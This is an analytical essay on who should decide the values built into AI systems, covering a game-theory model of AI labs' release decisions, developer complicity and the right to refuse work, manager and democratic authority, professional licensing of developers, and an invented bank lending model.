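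Anthropic therefore kept one commitment despite serious consequences in the same week that it loosened another. Competition could have justified dropping both. Because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of advanced AI. Anthropic can reply that competitors' sales don't make an unreliable model fit to choose targets, but they also don't make a model that could help someone build a biological weapon any less dangerous. A more practical difference may be that the red lines risked losing one group of customers, while a long pause could have left Anthropic behind the leading developers.

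### The competition argument

An invented example shows why a company might want to delay a release but not promise to. Two firms have each trained a powerful model whose safeguards need another six months. Each firm can wait or release its model now. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a firm, taking into account its profits, its reputation and the harm it would suffer from an accident.

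| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| Firm A releases | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If Firm B waits, Firm A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If Firm B releases, Firm A gets 4 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Firm A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and the same is true of Firm B. Both release and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm promises to wait whatever happens, the other does best by releasing, which gives it 10 and leaves the first firm with 1.

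A legal penalty can change the result. With a penalty of 4 for releasing early, a firm would get 6 if it released while the other waited, and nothing if both released early. Waiting would then be better whatever the other firm did, as it would be with any penalty above 3. With a penalty between 2 and 3, each firm would wait only if it expected the other to wait, so the firms would also need a way to check on each other.

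Even without a law, Firm A could promise to wait for as long as Firm B does. Firm B would then have to choose between waiting together for 8 and releasing together for 4, and it would wait. This works only if Firm B believes the promise and Firm A can see what Firm B is doing. Anthropic's new policy makes a similar promise, which applies when the company has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain catastrophic risk. But Anthropic judges the evidence, its board can change the promise, and one careless competitor would release the company from its obligation.

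Better ways of checking on competitors would therefore make conditional promises more useful. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Notebookcheck, they asked for an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible, not for an immediate stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the request. Endorsing it required little of the companies, but the tools could make it harder for any of them to say that it can't slow down because it doesn't know what its competitors are doing.

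The numbers in the table are also assumptions, and a company has an interest in exaggerating how much it would lose by waiting. If customers valued safety enough to raise the result for a firm that waits alone from 1 to 5, a firm would do better to wait even when its competitor released. OpenAI cancelled a model in September 2026 and was still among the leaders in November, so a company can survive a short delay, though it might not survive a pause of a year. The table also leaves out citizens, who would share the harm from an accident but have no say in whether either firm waits.

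Competition is also a poor excuse for dropping promises that a company can keep on its own with little disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of its most capable models. A company can do either without knowing what its competitors plan, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

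## Whose values should decide?

A company can keep all its commitments even if they are the wrong ones. Developers, managers and citizens can each give good reasons why their own values should decide what an AI system does, but those reasons often justify less than they seem to. For example, an engineer may be fully entitled to refuse a task, but that doesn't entitle them to choose the lending policy for a bank's applicants.

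### Are developers complicit in what they build?

Developers can argue that they share the blame for harm their systems do. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, of the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each of them is fully responsible for it. Someone who merely overlooks a wrong may be less than complicit if doing so made no difference to what happened. Complicity also comes in degrees, and a review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, lists four factors: how essential, central, close to the wrong and irreversible the contribution was.

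By these standards, the engineer who watched the garment-factory videos would have been seriously complicit in finishing the system, knowing that it would report workers for taking breaks during 15-hour days. The researcher who developed a general method for improving models was much less directly connected to any particular harm.

Writers disagree about how widely to spread the blame for harm involving AI. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that when AI is used in war, engineers and executives must each decide whether to act or resist, and that those who stay silent fail in their personal responsibility. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which is about hacking tools, is more lenient. It describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold everyone who contributed to a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, but adds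 that blaming toolmakers ordinarily requires that they could reasonably have foreseen the harm and had enough power to prevent it. This condition is fair to people who work on one small component, but what they could have foreseen has to include what a careful person would have found out. Otherwise, engineers could escape blame by not looking at evidence, such as a client's videos.

Developers also know things that nobody else does. The engineer at the invented bank can tell the managers that most of the extra loans to Group B will end in default. This is a good reason to listen to the engineer before choosing a policy. But someone can know how many people will default and still not know how to weigh a default against a missed chance to borrow.

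A common reply to developers with scruples is that someone else will do the work. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay on such excuses, gives the example of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that "if I don't do it, someone else will". The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a harder case, in which a chemist's refusal might lead to more weapons because his replacement would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

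The excuse depends on the prediction that someone else would do the work, which is often uncertain. After engineers interviewed or surveyed by Widder and colleagues turned down or left troubling projects, one company hired a replacement, but in another case the client cancelled the project. If everyone relied on the excuse, a team could build something that every member would prefer did not exist. The excuse is more convincing when the replacement would do more harm, but then the developer should be able to say what they will do differently. Taking a job to keep out someone worse prevents no harm if the engineer builds exactly what that person would have built.

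None of this gives developers authority over other people. They are not elected, and the practitioners surveyed by Jakesch and colleagues ranked values differently from the public. Ryan and colleagues want developers to have more say at work, but they warn that a developer who relies only on personal morals is likely to build a biased system, because the society it serves may have other priorities. They recommend that developers discuss such choices with others and consult existing ethics policies. Their warning applies to choices that a product imposes on its users. It applies much less to a developer who only wants to stop working on the product, because that decision imposes far less on other people.

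### Does a job change what is right?

Developers and managers often answer criticism by saying that they were doing their jobs. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, compares three views of what a job can excuse:

- **Balancing.** A job gives people extra reasons to act, which they must weigh against all their other reasons.
- **Shielding.** A legitimate job has its own moral code, and people doing the job can ignore everything outside it.
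- **Filtering.** A job requires or allows people to ignore some considerations but not others.

*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) examines professional excuses through the career of Charles-Henri Sanson. Louis XVI appointed Sanson executioner of Paris, and Sanson later executed the king. Applbaum concludes that a role ordinarily can't make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Russell classes this as a balancing view.

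Russell prefers filtering. In 1973 two American defence lawyers learned that their client had murdered two missing teenagers, and found the bodies where he said he had hidden them. They kept this secret for months, even when the victims' parents asked for information. Russell is inclined to think they had to, because a defence lawyer's role can require setting aside even reasons as strong as the parents' grief. He contrasts them with the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, whose job allows but doesn't require him to disregard the harm smoking does, so people can still criticise how he uses that freedom.

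Most jobs in AI companies seem closer to the lobbyist's than to the lawyers'. Suppose a product manager launches a chatbot that keeps people up at night, and the manager says the job was to increase use. The job may allow the manager to ignore a competitor's losses, but it probably doesn't require ignoring users' lost sleep, and the manager could have switched off the chatbot's tempting questions late in the evening.

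### What gives managers the right to decide?

Managers have the legal authority to run the company, and they know what it can afford. Rauterberg (2016), in a review of the philosopher Joseph Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, explains that under shareholder theory, managers should serve the owners within the law. The leading view in business ethics is stakeholder theory, under which managers should balance the interests of everyone the company affects.

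Stakeholder theory gives managers a great deal of power, although it sounds kinder to outsiders. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, points out that the economist Milton Friedman's defence of profit was largely an argument about democracy. Friedman thought that managers who pursue social goals act as public officials and should therefore be elected. When 181 American chief executives promised in 2019 to serve customers, staff, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, *The Economist* objected that ordinary people might have no say in what "society" wanted. The same objection applies to an AI company that decides for itself what will benefit humanity.

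However, a manager who cares only about profit and the law will leave outsiders unprotected wherever the law has gaps. Under Heath's alternative, the market failures approach, managers should seek profit, but not in ways that would be impossible in a perfectly competitive market, such as polluting or deceiving customers. In the earlier example, a company could spend $1 million to prevent $5 million of harm to people who weren't its customers. Heath's approach implies that the company should spend the money, even though it would save money on average by taking the risk.

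The approach doesn't tell the bank which lending policy to choose. Under Heath's efficiency standard, a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Moving loans from Group A to Group B helps some people and harms others, so the standard neither supports nor forbids it. Bennett makes a similar point about a company that sells fizzy drinks. Higher prices would help customers who regret drinking so much, while lower prices would suit those who are happy with their habits, so someone has to decide which customers come first.

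Bennett thinks managers should look for democratic guidance in such cases instead of relying on their own values. They can follow the spirit of existing laws, and where those give too little guidance, they can listen to public debate. A law gives one official answer but seldom deals with the details of a product. Public debate is more detailed, but it never ends in a vote, and people with money and power have more influence over it. Managers may also hear mostly what suits the company. Bennett accepts that this guidance reduces managers' discretion without removing it.

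The argument for managers also assumes that they will make the decisions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that some of them, usually at larger companies, thought other teams were handling responsible use. One described "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved a tool. If those colleagues assume the same about product managers, nobody decides, and the company releases the product with whatever settings it happens to have.

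### Can citizens and their governments decide well?

People in democracies normally expect choices that affect many people and involve competing values to be made democratically. A rejected loan applicant can campaign and vote to change a law but can't vote out the bank's directors.

Voters can choose between policies if they know what each would do, even though few could define a false positive rate. Experts can tell them, for example, how many people would get loans and how many of those would default. The surveys of experts and the public also found that the two groups differed more in their forecasts than in their values, and better information can narrow differences in forecasts. Bennett notes that some political theorists even expect inclusive processes to use knowledge better than small elites do. A shortage of time is a bigger problem than voters' lack of knowledge. Legislators already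 depend on staff and agencies for detail, so they can set general rules but not the threshold in every product.

Elected governments can also abuse their power. Their interests can differ from those of the citizens who elected them, and they may want to use AI to watch their critics. The US government reasonably argued that elected leaders, not Anthropic, should decide how to fight wars, but a federal court found that the same government had punished the company for its public criticism. A democratic mandate is therefore a good reason to obey a lawful rule about AI, but not to give officials whatever they ask for. Courts need to be able to stop abuses, and companies and employees should be free to decline the work.

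Elections give even less protection to people abroad. The Palestinians whose phone calls an Israeli military unit stored on Microsoft's cloud had no vote in the United States, where Microsoft is based. Even if American voters had approved of the contract, that would not have answered the Palestinians' objection. Human rights law is meant to protect people in this position, though it is often hard to enforce. In this case, employees and journalists did more than any voter to get the service stopped, but this kind of protection is unreliable because it depends on someone noticing. Developers and companies therefore have a better claim to refuse work when the people it may harm had no say in the decision.

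### Could AI development become a profession like medicine?

Doctors also have employers who want to save money, but their profession gives them more support when they resist. Mittelstadt identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- **A common aim and duties to match.** Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a legal duty to act in their patients' interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first.
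- **A long history of professional norms.** Doctors have revised their standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study.
- **Proven ways to apply principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees, policies and earlier cases to guide a decision. Methods for building values into software have mostly had their trials in universities, where people are more receptive to them than in companies.
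- **Personal accountability.** Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can end the doctor's career. The ACM can expel a programmer, who can then carry on working.

Mittelstadt acknowledges that medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence. He compared AI development with medicine in 2019, before the EU's AI Act introduced large fines. But those fines fall on companies, and individual developers still have no licence that can be revoked.

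Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with public-sector uses such as police facial recognition. He argues that it is odd to license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. A licence would supply some of the missing accountability. It could also help an engineer resist a manager, because the risk of losing a licence is harder to dismiss than personal discomfort.

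Licensing the people who build AI systems would be expensive. It would also be hard to decide who needed a licence and what to do about work done abroad, because large teams in several countries build these systems together. Exams and fees would keep out some capable self-taught programmers. A voluntary licence may also attract little demand. An American licensing exam for software engineers drew only 81 candidates between 2013 and 2019, when the exam board dropped it. A cheaper option would be to license only the person who approves a high-risk system before release, much as a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for many bridges. But a company might choose someone who rarely refuses approval, and a licensed person would still have to decide which kind of fairness to approve.

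A legal duty to the public would partly provide the common aim. The ACM's code already puts the public good first, but in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, reading it had no detectable effect on developers' decisions. Mittelstadt cites a review which found that a code reduces misconduct only if the organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it. The duty would therefore have to be enforced as well.

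The duty would also have to specify which members of the public it protects. A doctor can usually tell who the patient is, but the bank's engineer would owe the same duty to applicants in both groups and to savers, even though their interests conflict. If the duty were broad, courts could punish engineers for choosing between reasonable policies. A narrower duty to disclose known dangers and never falsify a test would be easier to follow. It would have covered Volkswagen's cheating software, but not the bank's dispute.

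A right to refuse work would protect developers' consciences without giving them power over the product. Many countries let doctors decline to perform abortions, often on condition that they tell the patient where else to go. At least one company in Widder and colleagues' survey let staff opt out of projects for military use. A general right would cause more difficulty at a small firm, where one engineer's refusal could stop a project, and colleagues would have to take on the extra work. Some people might also use it to avoid serving customers they dislike. The law could reduce these problems by limiting the right to particular tasks, requiring the developer to refuse openly and forbidding discrimination against customers.

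If everyone with doubts about a weapons project leaves it, the people who remain may be the least likely to notice when something is wrong. A right to refuse would therefore work better if people also had a way to stay and object.

### Ombudsmen, committees, audits and a watchdog

Ryan and colleagues propose that companies have ethics officers and review committees that employees can approach with concerns. Outside companies, they propose independent ombudsmen, ethics audits, a watchdog and organisations that help whistleblowers. They drew these proposals from their reading and workshops but did not test them, so the case for each depends mostly on what powers it would have.

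An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, would be most useful to a single employee in a dispute with a manager. An engineer who finds age bias in a hiring tool could ask for an outside opinion without going to a newspaper. But ombudsmen can usually only recommend, and an investigation could take months, which is too slow if the tool launches on Friday. The ombudsman would at least need access to company documents and the right to publish findings. An organisation for whistleblowers would need legal recognition, since California's SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

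Outside auditors could check whether the bank uses the fairness measure it announced, but they couldn't determine whether it chose the right one. If the bank pays them, they also have a reason not to upset it. A watchdog could compare many companies and notice problems that no single auditor would see. If it could demand records and stop a product, it would in effect be a regulator and need a mandate from parliament. Without such powers, it could only embarrass companies, as the members of Axon's ethics board did by resigning.

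A harder question is whether a review committee should consider the company's profits. If it does, it may repeat the managers' reasoning, and if it doesn't, it may block products that would do more good than harm. Russell describes a Canadian case that suggests an answer. In November 2007 the country's nuclear safety regulator kept a reactor at Chalk River closed because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe backup generators. The reactor made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals soon ran short. The regulator's president, Linda Keen, put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than international standards allow. She refused to weigh that risk against the shortage because her job was to judge only safety.

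Canada's House of Commons unanimously passed a law to restart the reactor. Keen accepted its right to do this and objected only to the ministers who had privately pressed her to change her ruling. The government later removed her from her post. Russell thinks both Keen and parliament did the right thing. A regulator who gives way whenever something else seems more urgent can't protect safety, while elected politicians are there to weigh everything together.

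A company's review committee could work in a similar way. It would judge only harm to people outside the company, and executives could overrule it only in writing, with reasons that a regulator could read. Executives would then find it harder to override ethical concerns without admitting it, but they could still choose badly, and unlike parliament they would have no public mandate. Committee members would also need protection from dismissal, as Keen's case shows.

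### Who should decide what at the bank?

The same idea can help divide up the decisions about the bank's lending model. The table shows one way to do this, with the best alternative for each choice.

| Choice | Who should decide | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Which fairness measures are acceptable | Parliament, with a regulator to settle details | The bank |
| The score an applicant needs | The bank's managers, using the developers' evidence | The developers |
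| How much profit to give up for equal access | Parliament sets a minimum, and the bank's owners can add to it | Taxpayers, who would pay for it |
| Whether to refuse to build the model | Each developer for their own work, the bank for itself, and parliament for everyone | The bank alone |

Two fairness measures, equal precision and equal approvals, give loans and debts to different people, and reasonable citizens can support either. The people affected should therefore have a say through parliament. The bank can reply that it knows its customers and that one rule may not suit every lender. This is a good reason for parliament to permit several measures and let each bank choose one, as long as it publishes its choice. Until parliament acts, the bank still has to choose, and it can do no better than follow Bennett's advice to look to the law and public debate.

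**The threshold.** The bank earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 15 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying. Suppose a repaid loan is also worth 10 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower 25. If the bank counts these effects too, the break-even point rises to about 67%. Setting a threshold therefore means deciding whose losses count, even when the choice looks purely commercial. Managers should make that decision within the law, because they answer for the bank's losses and can adjust the threshold when conditions change. Developers have a serious rival claim because they know best how reliable the scores are, but that knowledge doesn't settle whose losses should count. They should show managers what several thresholds would do and leave the choice to them.

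**The acceptable loss.** Equal approvals would cost the bank 175. That money belongs to the bank's owners, who can reasonably object if managers give it away. But if each bank decides alone, the most generous one will be at a disadvantage, so parliament should set any minimum loss that banks must accept. The rival view is that taxpayers should pay, for instance through loan guarantees, because the whole country wants equal access and a bank in a poor area would otherwise bear more of the cost. That view would be better if the required loss were large enough to drive lenders out of poor areas. Neither plan would protect borrowers who default, so parliament should count their losses as well as the bank's.

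**Refusal to build.** A developer who thinks the model is unjust should be free to leave the project, and the bank should be free not to use such a model, but only parliament should be able to ban these models everywhere. The bank can object that the developer agreed to do the work and that it can't run a business if staff choose their tasks. This objection is strong if only one of the bank's engineers understands the model, and a notice period would be a fair compromise. During that period, the developer should explain why they think the model is unjust and hand over the work, and should not change Group B's threshold without telling anyone.
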